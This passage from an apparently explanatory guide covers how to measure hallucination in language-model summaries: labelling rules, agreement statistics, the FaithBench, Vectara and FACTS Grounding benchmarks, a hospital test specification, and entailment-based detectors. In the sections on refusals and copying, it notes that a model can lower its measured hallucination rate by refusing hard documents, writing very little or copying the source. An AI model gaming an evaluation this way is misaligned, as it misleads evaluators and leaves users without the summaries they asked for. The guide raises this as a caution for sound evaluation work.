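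Ding and colleagues instruct LLM judges to allow wording that is weaker or less certain than the document and to treat stronger wording as possible fabrication. Bao and colleagues similarly reject "The Earth was flat" as a summary of "The Earth was believed flat". This is a good rule for most cases, but weaker wording can mislead too. If a source reports that most patients recovered, "some patients recovered" follows from it, but a reader would picture a worse result.

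Published rules differ on whether a summary may drop an attribution. Suppose the source states that, according to a company, its revenue increased, and the summary states only that revenue increased. Akbar and colleagues label this "partially supported" and count it as unsupported in their final score. Ding and colleagues treat quotations and citations with a clear source as reliable, so a summary may state their contents as fact and has to preserve uncertainty only for anonymous claims.

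Ding's rule suits news articles, where reporters attribute nearly everything and a summary that did the same would be clumsy. The stricter rule is better where the speaker may be wrong or have a stake in the matter. In a medical record, for example, "The patient reports drinking no alcohol" means something different from "The patient drinks no alcohol".

### Overgeneralisation

A summary can also drop the limits on a research finding. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined 4,900 summaries by ten models of abstracts and articles from leading science and medical journals. They classed a conclusion as generalised if it had at least one of three features:

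- It described a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- It used the present tense for a result.
- It recommended an action.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. When DeepSeek was given a plain request to summarise them, 46 of its summaries did. Peters and Chin-Yee report the difference, 26%, as the overgeneralisation rate. This rate is net, since 29 summaries were broader than their abstracts and three were narrower. Rates for DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B ranged from 26% to 73%, depending on the model and the instruction. Rates for Claude models ranged from −1% to 20%.

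Some of these cases are plainly unsupported claims. One abstract concluded that weekly dulaglutide, at two stated doses, controlled blood sugar better than placebo through 26 weeks among young people with type 2 diabetes who were receiving certain treatments or none. LLaMA's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. The summary left out the doses, the duration and the comparison with placebo, and it added a claim about safety that the conclusion described here did not make.

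Other changes are much smaller. An abstract reported that bariatric surgery "was associated" with less cancer among adults with obesity. DeepSeek changed "was" to "is", but still specified adults with obesity and presented the result as the study's conclusion. Most readers would understand both sentences the same way.

Peters and Chin-Yee tested whether the broader claims were faithful to the original text, not whether they were scientifically justified. A workable rule for labelling hallucinations is to reject a claim that drops a population, dose, duration or comparison on which the finding depends, and to treat a change of tense alone as a doubtful case.

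Their comparison with human writers is evidence that summaries don't have to generalise. In NEJM Journal Watch, experts' summaries of 100 medical articles were not significantly more likely than the articles themselves to contain generalised conclusions. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of the same articles as in the experts'.

### Misattribution and errors in the source

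The claim that the patient has been vomiting attaches a fact from the source to the wrong person. A labeller who searches the note for "vomiting" will find the word and may mark the claim as supported, so the guide should tell labellers to check who did what. Strictly, the claim is an unsupported addition, because the note doesn't rule out that the patient vomited too. In another case from Ding and colleagues, an article describes a featherweight fight as José Aldo's eighth title defence, and the summary calls it Conor McGregor's. That is a contradiction, because the article makes clear that McGregor is the challenger.

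A claim that corrects an error in the source counts as unsupported, as with the museum's opening year. Accepting such corrections would require labellers to check whether every claim is true. The formal definitions above don't cover them, because Ding and colleagues assume that the document and outside knowledge never conflict.

When a source contradicts itself, there may be no clear answer to whether a summary's claim is supported, and several research teams remove such documents. A hospital that tests summaries of real letters can't remove all of them without making the test unrealistic, so it needs a separate label for claims that rest on contradictory passages.

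### Omissions

If the summary had left out the review altogether, that would have been an omission, not a hallucination. A dropped detail is an omission if every remaining claim still follows from the source. If dropping it leaves a claim that the source does not support, as dropping "if no better" did, that claim is a hallucination.

Hallucination and omission need separate scores because a model can avoid hallucinations by writing very little. *UniSumEval (2024)*, a collection of human judgements of summaries, measures faithfulness as the share of summary sentences that are correct and completeness as the share of key facts that a reader could infer from the summary. Language models generate candidate key facts, and people check that each is correct, significant and relevant.

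If all five facts in the note count as key, the summary "Cough for two weeks" scores 100% for faithfulness and 20% for completeness. People could disagree about whether the wife's vomiting is a key fact, which is one reason to keep omissions out of the hallucination count.

### Having people apply the rule

The evaluator first writes a guide with the rule, a decision for each kind of borderline case and an example of each decision. The guide should tell labellers to ignore whether a claim is true. In their instructions, Bao and colleagues warn labellers not to confuse "faithful" with "factual".

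A series of short questions works better than one broad question. In a pilot for *FEQA (2020)*, an earlier study of faithfulness, workers disagreed about whether nonsense such as "Chelsea beat Chelsea 5-3" was faithful. In the revised procedure, workers first judged whether the sentence made sense, and only later whether it was faithful. Ding and colleagues' software also recorded intermediate answers, such as whether the document supported the sentence, and rejected any final label inconsistent with them.

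A pilot then shows what the guide has missed. Bao and colleagues tried their guide on 30 summaries and found that annotators did not know European sports terms and that many source passages were inconsistent. They inspected all the passages and removed those with either problem. Pilot labels should not count towards the result, because the rule may change afterwards.

In the main round, two people label every item independently, without knowing which model wrote it. Software that highlights relevant passages can save time, but Krishna and colleagues found it useful only when the summary copied heavily from the source or was mostly correct. An unsupported claim has no matching passage, so a labeller still has to read the rest of the source.

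When annotators disagree, either a third person decides or the annotators discuss the case. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *AraHalluEval*, used a third expert to settle disagreements over 12 models' summaries of 100 Arabic texts. Bao and colleagues had annotators discuss their differences but encouraged them to keep a label if they were confident in it. Either way, the evaluator should keep the original labels and calculate agreement from them, because annotators' answers are no longer independent once they have discussed a case.

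### Measuring agreement

The percentage of matching labels is a misleading measure when hallucinations are rare, because two people who accept almost everything will agree almost all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The table shows two invented pairs of labellers, each with 100 claims.

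| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag the claim | 10 | 0 |
| Only one labeller flags it | 5 + 5 | 5 + 5 |
| Neither flags it | 80 | 90 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 74.5% | 90.5% |
| κ | 0.61 | −0.05 |

In the first pair, each labeller flags 15 of the 100 claims, so chance agreement is 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.745, and κ = (0.90 − 0.745) ÷ 0.255 = 0.61. In the second pair, each labeller flags five claims, and they never flag the same one. They still agree on 90% of the labels, but κ is about −0.05, which is slightly worse than chance and gives no evidence that they share an idea of what a hallucination is.

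Some studies use a variant that fixes chance agreement at 50%, which would give both pairs 0.80 and hide the difference. Akbar and colleagues used this variant for the check of extracted claims, where 93.5% agreement becomes (0.935 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.87. They report an ordinary kappa of 0.44, which is moderate, for the labels themselves. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but people may well find it easier to agree on what a summary claims than on whether the source supports it.

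*STORYSUMM (2024)*, a study of story summaries, compares labels from ordinary annotators, experts and a hybrid procedure. Agreement within the expert and hybrid groups was lower than among the ordinary annotators, with kappa between 0.2 and 0.4, probably because they judged whole summaries. Both procedures caught 93% of the unfaithful summaries with easy errors but a smaller share of those with hard ones, so even expert labels need a second reader.

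Agreement can also be high because a rule is easy to apply. Peters and Chin-Yee report kappa values from 0.79 to 0.95 between their coders and an independent researcher who did not know where each text came from. Their coders looked largely for grammatical features such as tense, so the agreement is evidence that people could find those features reliably, but not that every change of tense misleads a reader.

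### FaithBench: labels for hard cases

The final version of FaithBench, Bao and colleagues' collection of hard cases, appeared in 2025. It has 750 summaries, with ten models each summarising the same 75 passages. Its figures differ slightly from those of the 2024 preprint quoted in the first section.

The passages came from Vectara's leaderboard, and some are meant to induce errors. One mentions the song "Hourglass" by the duo Disclosure and the album *Hourglass* by James Taylor. GPT-4o's summary put the song on Taylor's album.

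To find hard cases, Bao and colleagues ran five detectors on the summaries and looked for disagreement. They kept passages for which at least seven of the ten summaries had split the detectors, then removed the unsuitable ones. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists, marked spans and gave each one of three labels:

- **Benign:** clearly a hallucination, but one that world knowledge, common sense or reasoning supports and a reader would accept.
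- **Questionable:** not clearly a hallucination, because people may differ.
- **Unwanted:** clearly a hallucination, and not benign.

A summary with no marked spans was labelled "consistent". Any other summary took the worst label that any annotator had given, on a scale from "benign" to "unwanted". Maynez and colleagues used nearly the opposite rule, which required all three annotators to mark the same word.

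| Model | Unwanted | Unwanted or questionable | All three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 53.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.0% | 53.3% | 61.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.0% | 54.7% | 68.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.0% | 61.3% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.3% | 66.7% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56.0% | 64.0% | 69.3% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 65.3% | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| Command R | 68.0% | 84.0% | 92.0% |
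| Mistral 7B | 69.3% | 77.3% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.3% | 78.7% | 85.3% |

These rates cover only summaries on which the detectors disagree, so they can differ from the rate across all summaries. Suppose a model writes 1,000 summaries, of which 50 contain hallucinations. If the detectors disagree on 100 summaries, and 40 of those contain hallucinations, the rate is 40% among the disputed summaries but 5% overall. Calculating the overall rate would also require labels for the other 900. Bao and colleagues warn that their rates and rankings may not hold for all summaries.

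The labelling rule matters here as well. Ding and colleagues reused passages and summaries from FaithBench, left out the documents that were shortest relative to their summaries, and relabelled the rest. They found that only 3% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sentences contradicted the source or were fabricated. At about five sentences per summary, at most roughly 15% of its summaries would contain such a sentence, compared with 48% labelled "unwanted" in FaithBench. Different documents explain some of the gap, but the out-dependent category and the practice of taking the worst label from any annotator may also contribute.

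Agreement among the annotators fell when intermediate labels were added. Bao and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like kappa but works with any number of labellers. Alpha was 0.75 for "consistent" against "unwanted", 0.68 with "benign" as a third category, and 0.58 with "questionable" as the third category and "benign" merged into "consistent". In the first round, when annotators worked independently, even specialists missed errors, and agreement was sometimes as low as 0. Discussion then raised it considerably.

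The detectors did little better than guessing on summaries selected because five of them disagreed. The best detector reached a balanced accuracy of 62%, and most were between 50% and 60%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on hallucinated summaries and on clean ones, so random guessing would score 50%. Whenever five detectors disagree on a yes-or-no question, at least one of them is wrong, so selecting such cases lowers the scores of those five, and they would do better on ordinary summaries.

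### Is yes or no enough?

Reiter objects to studies that treat every statement as either a hallucination or not. He argues that some errors do far more damage than others, which calls for a separate grade of severity. He also points to cases with no clear answer. Readers disagreed about a sentence on a basketball team's "frontcourt" because some took the word to mean three players and others two. A tourist attraction 10 km away may or may not be "close". The number of errors in a text can also depend on how someone analyses it.

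This objection doesn't rule out a binary label if labellers can set doubtful cases aside and the evaluator reports how many there were. In one of their detector tests, Ding and colleagues remove out-dependent and ambiguous sentences and sort the rest into faithful and unfaithful. They call a sentence ambiguous when two readings of it would get different labels, which happened in fewer than 1% of cases.

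In their figures, about 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful and 16% were doubtful. With only two labels, the unfaithful rate could have been anything from 6% to 22%, depending on how the labellers decided the doubtful cases. In the eight-claim example, an evaluator could separately report three unsupported claims (the vomiting, the infection and the unconditional review) and one doubtful claim (that amoxicillin is an antibiotic).

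However, annotators can use the doubtful category to avoid difficult decisions, and they may disagree about what belongs in it, as they did over "questionable" cases in FaithBench. Removing doubtful cases also favours models that produce many of them, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet in FaithBench.

A doubtful category also fails to catch the basketball report, in which both scores are correct but the reader is misled about which team Isaiah Thomas plays for. Reiter would count any statement that leads a reader to believe something untrue as a hallucination. The equivalent in a faithfulness test is a separate yes-or-no question about whether the summary as a whole leaves a reader believing anything that the source does not support.

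## Choosing the documents, the instructions and the rule for refusals

Even with a fixed labelling rule, a model's hallucination rate depends on what the evaluator asks it to summarise and how. In FaithBench, which contains only hard cases, annotators found clear and unwanted hallucinations in 40% of GPT-4o's summaries. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports a rate of 15.85% for GPT-4o on the leaderboard of FaithJudge, an LLM judge that uses people's labels for other models' output on the same articles. The two tests used different articles and judges, and perhaps different versions of GPT-4o, so neither figure means much without the name of the test.

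### Vectara's leaderboard before and after November 2025

Vectara asks each model to summarise an article. Its detector, HHEM, scores each summary between 0 and 1, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. A summary that scores 0.49 therefore counts the same as one that scores 0.02, and raising the threshold to 0.7 would increase the rate of any model with summaries between 0.5 and 0.7.

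Vectara sells the detector that does the scoring and software that corrects hallucinations, and advertises both at the end of its announcement of the new leaderboard. It therefore has a commercial interest in the subject, though this doesn't show that the figures are wrong. Outsiders can't rerun the test because Vectara keeps the articles private and the current detector, HHEM-2.3, is closed. They can run an open version, HHEM-2.1-Open, on their own documents, but its results may differ.

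In November 2025, Vectara replaced its test set because the leading models had bunched together at the top.

| | Old leaderboard | New leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 1,000 | 7,731 |
| Content | Short texts, mostly CNN and Daily Mail news | Ten subjects, including law, medicine and finance |
| Longest article | Not stated | 32,000 tokens, or about 24,000 words |
| Detector | HHEM-2.1 (August 2025) | HHEM-2.3 (May 2026) |
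| GPT-5 | 1.4% (high reasoning setting) | Above 10%, reportedly 15.1% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | Above 10% |

The description of the old articles comes from SourcePulse's *hallucination-leaderboard by vectara*, a directory entry for the project.

The two models' hallucination rates rose because the test changed, not because the models became less reliable. The articles, the instruction and apparently the detector all changed, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the rise. Separating their effects would require running the same model on the old articles with the new instruction and detector, then changing one thing at a time.

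On the new articles, a model's general ability did not reliably predict how often it hallucinated. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest hallucination rate at 3.3%, while Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, hallucinated in 13.6% of its summaries. Several other models built to reason at length before answering also exceeded 10%. These models may draw more inferences, which the instruction forbids, but Vectara did not test that explanation.

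Vectara last updated the leaderboard on 11 May 2026. The rates of 9% to 12% given earlier for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 are from that month and are not comparable with GPT-5's old rate of 1.4%.

### Subject and difficulty

Vectara classes 3,792 of its new articles as low complexity and 3,939 as high. One low-complexity article is a first-person news feature about panic attacks. One high-complexity article is a passage from a chip's reference manual that explains how the signals at sixteen pins determine how the device starts. Pins 0 to 4 set the order in which it tries different start-up methods, and pins 5 to 7 are reserved, so a summary that gets one digit wrong changes the instructions.

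Besides rising with complexity, hallucination rates differed between subjects, with similar patterns across models. An average over all the articles therefore depends on the mix. Suppose a model hallucinates in 4% of summaries of easy texts and 16% of summaries of hard ones:

| Test set | Share of hard texts | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| A news site's articles | 10% | 5.2% |
| Vectara's mix | 51% | 10.1% |
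| An engineering firm's manuals | 90% | 14.8% |

An evaluator choosing a model for one organisation should draw documents at random from those the organisation summarises. Hand-picked difficult documents can show how a model fails, but the evaluator should report the hallucination rate on them in a separate row.

### The length of the source and the length of the summary

The higher rates that Vectara found for longer articles may have several causes. A longer article gives a model more opportunities to confuse facts. Long articles may also be more technical, and they lead to longer summaries.

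The last effect is built into the instruction, which limits a summary to 20% of the length of the article. The articles range from 50 to 24,000 words, so the limit ranges from 10 words to 4,800. Each additional claim is another chance to make an error. If every claim has a 1% chance of being a hallucination, independently of the others, the chance that a summary contains at least one is:

- 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% for a summary with 10 claims
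- 1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 33.1% for a summary with 40 claims

The second summary is more than three times as likely to contain a hallucination, even though the model is equally reliable on each claim. To isolate the effect of source length, an evaluator can ask for a summary of about 150 words for every source, or count hallucinations per claim.

### Several documents at once

*From Single to Multi* (Belem, Maekawa and colleagues, 2024) reports that when models summarised several documents, on average up to 75% of the content of their summaries was hallucinated.

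Belem and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2 72B on sets of 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 documents, with 500 sets of each size. The documents averaged about 750 words and were either news articles or conversations, such as medical appointments. All were artificial, and their creators had built them around lists of planned facts, so the researchers knew which facts each one contained. The models had to list, in bullet points, the information in a set about one subtopic.

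GPT-4o-mini, acting as the judge, compared each bullet point with the planned facts about that subtopic. A point counted as hallucinated if it didn't even partly match any of them. The average rates ran from about 20% to 45% for news and from 52% to 75% for conversations. Whether partial matches counted as correct made little difference to the news rates but could shift the conversation rates by around 30%.

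The judge compared the points only with the planned facts, not with the documents. It therefore counted true statements about other subtopics as hallucinations, along with remarks too general to match any planned fact. Two of the researchers then checked over 700 points against the documents, using only sets of two documents. In the news summaries, fabrications made up at most 9% of any model's errors, and misrepresented details made up 9% to 37%. Most errors were off-topic, repetitive or uninformative.

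In a faithfulness test, fabrications and misrepresented details count as hallucinations. When the task was simply to summarise a subtopic, these two types made up about 40% of Qwen 2's errors, the highest share of any model tested. If the same share applied to the highest average error rate for news, 45%, about 18% of all points would have been unfaithful. The breakdown may be different for the conversations, which produced the 75% figure. Belem and colleagues describe the models as "fairly faithful" to the documents.

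Increasing the number of documents from two to ten changed most models' error rates by no more than about 5 percentage points and raised Gemini's by less than 10, but the models left out a much larger share of the relevant facts. Ten documents come to only about 7,500 words, so the result may not hold for the longest articles on Vectara's leaderboard.

Points later in a list were less accurate than earlier ones, except for the first three, where models often put vague opening remarks. Belem and colleagues also traced errors to their source documents by looking for strings of 50 characters that appeared in both. In three of the five models, slightly more errors came from the last documents in the input. Evaluators should therefore check whole summaries, not just their openings, and vary the order of the documents.

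### Public or private documents

The old leaderboard relied mainly on a public collection of CNN and Daily Mail articles, which researchers have long used to train and test summarisation software. A model may have been trained on both an article and its published summary. Vectara keeps the new collection private so that developers can't tune their models to it.

Because the document set is private, outsiders can't look up a flagged summary and check whether the detector was right. Keeping the set private also doesn't ensure that the text is new to the model. Vectara's two example articles, the news feature and the chip manual, both come from published sources, and a model may have trained on either. That training could help the model read the text correctly or lead it to add details from memory.

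A hospital's own letters are much less likely than published documents to have appeared in training data. They stay private only if the company running the model does not keep them or train on them, so the evaluator should confirm this before sending any. It also helps to hold back some documents for testing later versions of the model.

### Wording the instruction

Vectara tells the model to write a concise, factual summary that uses only the passage, keeps its tone and has no introductory remarks. It also tells the model "Do not infer." If a doctor's note mentions a patient's wife and the summary calls the patient married, the summary disobeys the instruction but contains no hallucination under the source-alone rule. The instruction may encourage copying, because copying is the safest way to obey it.

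The length limit can produce odd results with short texts. The doctor's note has 21 words, so a 20% limit allows only about four, such as "Cough for two weeks".

A different instruction can change the rate even for the same documents. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study of research summaries, the share of overgeneralised conclusions depended partly on how they worded the request. In another part of their experiment, Belem and colleagues asked for only information that appeared in more than one document, and the measured hallucination rate rose by about 10 points for news and 4 for conversations. Much of the increase came from the scoring, which now counted a well-supported point as an error if it appeared in only one document.

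An evaluator should use the exact instruction that real users will give. If users will type "Summarise this", a test with four strict rules will show little about the summaries they will get. Running both instructions on the same documents shows how much the strict rules help. A large gap between the two hallucination rates suggests that the model can keep to the source but doesn't do so by default.

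### One summary or several

Most language models choose their words partly at random, so one request may produce a clean summary and the next a hallucination. Suppose a model hallucinates in 20% of its summaries of a particular letter, and an evaluator requests three. If the attempts are independent, the results depend heavily on how the evaluator combines them:

| Rule | Chance that the letter counts as hallucinated |
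|---|---|
| Take one summary at random | 20% |
| Count the letter if any of the three contains a hallucination | 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8% |
| Keep the best of the three | 0.2³ = 0.8% |

For a product that shows the user one summary, the average over all three attempts is the right figure. Counting just the best attempt is legitimate only if the product itself generates several summaries and selects one.

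Some systems select from several attempts. Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, had a model write several summaries, then used software to select sentences from them that were relevant, well supported and not repetitive. On Multi-News, where each source consists of several news articles, this raised Llama-3-8B's score on the detector MiniCheck from 60.5 to 83.2. The resulting summaries shared fewer words with human-written reference summaries.

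Part of that gain comes from the method itself, since sentences that software selects because the source supports them will tend to score well when other software checks them for support. But people who compared the summaries without knowing which was which also found the selected ones more consistent, though slightly less coherent. An evaluator should test such a system as a whole and shouldn't compare its rate with the rate for a model that had only one attempt.

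### When a model declines

Vectara instructs the model to reply with a fixed sentence if the text is missing, unreadable, irrelevant or insufficient. It calculates the hallucination rate only from the articles the model summarises, and publishes the answer rate separately. A refusal makes no claim about the article, so it would be odd to call it a hallucination. But Vectara acknowledges that a model could lower its hallucination rate by refusing difficult articles.

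In the March 2026 table, Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, combined a low hallucination rate with an answer rate of only 80.7%. It left roughly 1,490 of the 7,731 articles without a summary. How it would have done on them is unknown, but the possible range is easy to calculate. With *a* for the answer rate and *h* for the hallucination rate among the summaries it wrote, the rate over all articles would lie between

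*a* × *h* and *a* × *h* + (1 − *a*).

If *h* were 4%, the range would be 3.2% to 22.5%. The upper end assumes that every missing summary would contain a hallucination, which is very unlikely, but a model that refuses hard articles would probably hallucinate more often on them than on the rest.

Vectara includes only models with an answer rate of at least 95% in its chart of the 25 best. This excludes the extreme cases, but even a 5% refusal rate matters when hallucination rates are low. A model at that threshold could skip 387 articles and, with a hallucination rate of 3.3% on the rest, produce only 242 summaries with hallucinations. An evaluator comparing two models can avoid this problem by also calculating their hallucination rates on just the articles that both summarised.

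A refusal is correct when the documents contain nothing on the requested subtopic. Belem and colleagues tested 250 such cases, telling the models to answer "No insights found" if there was nothing relevant. Llama 3.1 70B did so 71% of the time for news, while GPT-3.5 Turbo did so only 21% of the time for conversations. GPT-4o wrote a summary anyway in up to 44% of cases. All the models were more likely to write one when given more documents, though Llama was affected least.

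A test made up entirely of usable documents can't detect whether a model writes a summary when it should refuse. The evaluator should therefore add some items where a refusal is the right answer, such as blank scans, wrong attachments and requests about topics the document doesn't cover, and score them separately.

### FACTS Grounding and answers that miss the request

Google DeepMind (2024) handled refusals differently in FACTS Grounding, a test with 1,719 examples. Each example pairs a document of up to 32,000 tokens with a request for a detailed answer based on it. The documents cover medicine, law, technology, finance and retail, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of AI benchmarks. None of the requests involve creative writing, mathematics or complex reasoning. The test has 860 public examples and 859 private ones, so outsiders can inspect half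 of it without giving developers the rest.

In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), judges first disqualify any response that does not address the user's request, then check whether the document fully supports each remaining response. A refusal or an evasive answer therefore fails even if it contains nothing false.

The two approaches can rank models differently. Suppose two models each receive 100 usable documents:

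| | Cautious model | Willing model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 20 | 0 |
| Summaries with a hallucination | 4 | 8 |
| Summaries without one | 76 | 92 |
| Hallucination rate, refusals excluded | 4 ÷ 80 = 5% | 8 ÷ 100 = 8% |
| Pass rate, refusals counted as failures | 76% | 92% |

The cautious model scores higher under the first method, and the willing model scores higher under the second. Both results are useful because a single pass rate can't distinguish a hallucination, which can mislead a reader, from a refusal, which only leaves them to read the document.

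The first version of FACTS Grounding used three judges: Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* notes the risk that a judge will favour models from its own family. Combining judges from three companies reduces the effect of any one judge's preference, although all three could still miss the same errors. Like Vectara, Google has an interest in the outcome of its own test, since its models compete in it.

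At launch, Google DeepMind put Gemini 2.0 Flash in first place out of nine models, with 83.6%. The standings in LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a list of 13 models by a benchmark aggregator, are led by three later Google models:

| Model | Grounding score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 87.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 84.1% |

These appear to be scores on the first version of the test, and they are for models from 2025, so they don't show how the newest systems rank. A score of 87.8% doesn't mean that 12.2% of responses contained hallucinations, because the failures include disqualified responses.

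Google has since released a second version with improved judges, as one of four tests in a larger FACTS suite. The other three cover recall from memory, web search and questions about images, and the suite's overall score is the average of all four. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports accuracy below 50% on the image tasks. A model's overall score can therefore be low for reasons unrelated to documents, so the grounding score alone is more useful for judging summarisation.

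### Saying little, and copying

A model that makes fewer claims or copies sentences from the source can reduce its hallucination rate without becoming more accurate. Vectara's instruction sets a maximum length but no minimum, so a ten-word summary of a long manual is acceptable. The table compares three invented systems on the same documents, again on the assumption that errors are independent.

| System | Claims per summary | Hallucinated claims | Summaries with a hallucination | Key facts covered |
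|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes detailed summaries | 20 | 1% | 18% | 80% |
| Writes brief summaries | 4 | 1% | 4% | 25% |
| Copies the first three sentences | 6 | 0% | 0% | 30% |

Ranking the systems by the share of summaries with a hallucination would put the copying system first and the detailed one last. Counting hallucinations per claim removes the brief system's advantage but not the copying system's. Only the last column shows how much a reader would miss.

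Vectara publishes average summary length, which helps to identify models that write very short summaries. It can't replace a measure of completeness, because a 50-word summary may contain all the important facts or cover only the opening of the document. To measure completeness, the evaluator needs to list the key facts in each document before seeing any summaries. This is less convenient than a test without reference answers, but listing five facts takes less work than writing a reference summary.

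Copying is not always a fault, since exact wording may be best for a drug dose or a contract clause. An evaluator can report how much of each summary consists of runs of, say, eight or more words taken unchanged from the source. It is also useful to compare models with a simple program that copies the source's opening sentences. If a model hallucinates less often than its rivals but covers no more key facts than this program, it is doing little summarising.

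A summary can mislead even when all its text is copied from the source. If a letter gives a suspected diagnosis in its first paragraph and rules it out in its last, a summary that copies only the first paragraph leaves the reader with the wrong diagnosis.

### A test specification

The following specification is for a hospital that wants to summarise clinic letters. The quantities are examples, and the evaluator should set the actual values before generating any summaries.

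| Decision | Specification |
|---|---|
| Main documents | Draw 300 letters at random from the past year. Report results by specialty and by length as well as overall. |
| Several sources | Add 30 sets of two to five letters about the same patient. Vary their order and report them separately. |
| Documents to refuse | Add 30 blank, unreadable or wrongly attached files. Report them separately. |
| Privacy | Remove patients' names and use only a service that will not keep the letters or train on them. Reserve another 100 letters for future versions of the model. |
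| Instruction | Use the wording planned for the real system, including a sentence for refusals. Repeat the test with a plain request to summarise. |
| Length | Ask for 100 to 150 words, and leave out letters shorter than 300 words. |
| Model | Record the exact version, date and settings. |
| Repetition | Generate three summaries of each document and keep all of them. |
| Labelling | Apply the source-alone rule to each claim, without telling labellers which model wrote the summary. |
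| Refusals | Exclude them from the hallucination rate. Count them as failures in the pass rate. |
| Completeness | Have two clinicians agree on five key facts per letter before they see any summaries. |
| Copying | Measure the share of words in copied runs of eight or more. Include a program that copies the opening 150 words. |
| Pass | Require a summary with no hallucination and at least four of the five key facts. |

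For one model and one instruction, the results could look like this:

| Measure | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Answer rate | 882 of 900 requests (98.0%) |
| Summaries with a hallucination | 62 of 882 (7.0%) |
| Pass rate | 720 of 900 requests (80.0%) |
| Key facts covered | 84% |
| Average length | 131 words |
| Words in copied runs | 22% |
| Summaries of several letters with a hallucination | 13 of 88 (14.8%) |
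| Correct refusals of unusable files | 72 of 90 (80.0%) |

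## Detecting unsupported claims with software

Labelling every claim by hand soon becomes impractical. The hospital test in the previous section produces 882 summaries for one model and one instruction. If each contains ten claims, there are 8,820 claims to label. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, spent about four minutes on each example they checked by hand. At that pace, one person would need about 588 hours. Their examples were unusually hard, but even at one minute per claim the work would take 147 hours.

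Most evaluators therefore use a detector, software that labels a claim or summary as supported or not, and have people check a sample of its labels. The main kinds of detector are easiest to compare on a single claim. In the earlier example, the doctor's note contains the sentence "Wife has been vomiting", and the summary claims that the patient has been vomiting.

### Entailment models

An entailment model takes a premise and a hypothesis and estimates the probability that the premise implies the hypothesis. To test a summary, the evaluator uses the source as the premise and a sentence or claim from the summary as the hypothesis. *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) counts a probability above 0.5 as support, which is a common choice.

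The first attempts to use these models on summaries worked badly. According to *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026), researchers found in 2019 that models trained on the standard entailment collections did not transfer well to summaries. FactCC, from 2020, used artificially generated training examples instead. *SummaC* (2021) attributed the failures to what Goswami and Kurra describe as a mismatch in text size. The models had learned from pairs of sentences, but researchers were giving them whole documents.

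SummaC's solution was to split both texts into sentences and score every pair. The scores below are invented.

| Sentence in the note | "The patient took amoxicillin last week." | "The patient has been vomiting." |
|---|---|---|
| Cough for two weeks. | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| No fever. | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Took amoxicillin last week. | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Wife has been vomiting. | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Review in ten days if no better. | 0.02 | 0.01 |
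| **Highest score** | **0.96** | **0.20** |

In *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization*, Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues describe two ways of combining such scores. The simpler one averages the highest score for each summary sentence. The other uses a small trained network to combine all the scores for a sentence. Here the simple average is 0.58, so a summary of these two sentences would pass a cut-off of 0.5, although one of them is unsupported. An evaluator who wants to find errors should keep the score for each sentence.

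Comparing single sentences can also fail when a summary sentence combines facts from several source sentences. No single sentence in the note implies "A patient with a two-week cough and no fever took amoxicillin", so every score could be low even though the note supports the claim. *SummaC* tested eight ways of splitting the texts. Comparing each summary sentence with one or two source sentences at a time worked best, and results got worse when the pieces of the source were smaller than those of the summary.

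Entailment models take little compute to run and are still in use. *Faithful by Design* (2026) applied a small one to 1,800 summaries of clinical trials, written by three language models for three audiences. The faithfulness score was the share of summary sentences with an entailment probability above 0.5. The paper used the whole trial record as the premise, an approach SummaC was designed to avoid.

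### Question-answering checks

FEQA and a similar method called QAGS took another early approach, turning the summary into questions. For the vomiting claim, one program writes the question "Who has been vomiting?", and another answers it from the note. The summary's answer is "the patient" but the note's is "wife", so the software marks the claim as unsupported.

This works well for swapped names, but it depends on the first program generating the right question. Comparing answers word by word also produces false alarms, since "two weeks" and "fourteen days" do not match. A later method, Q2, used an entailment model to compare the answers, which made it less sensitive to wording.

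### Small trained checkers

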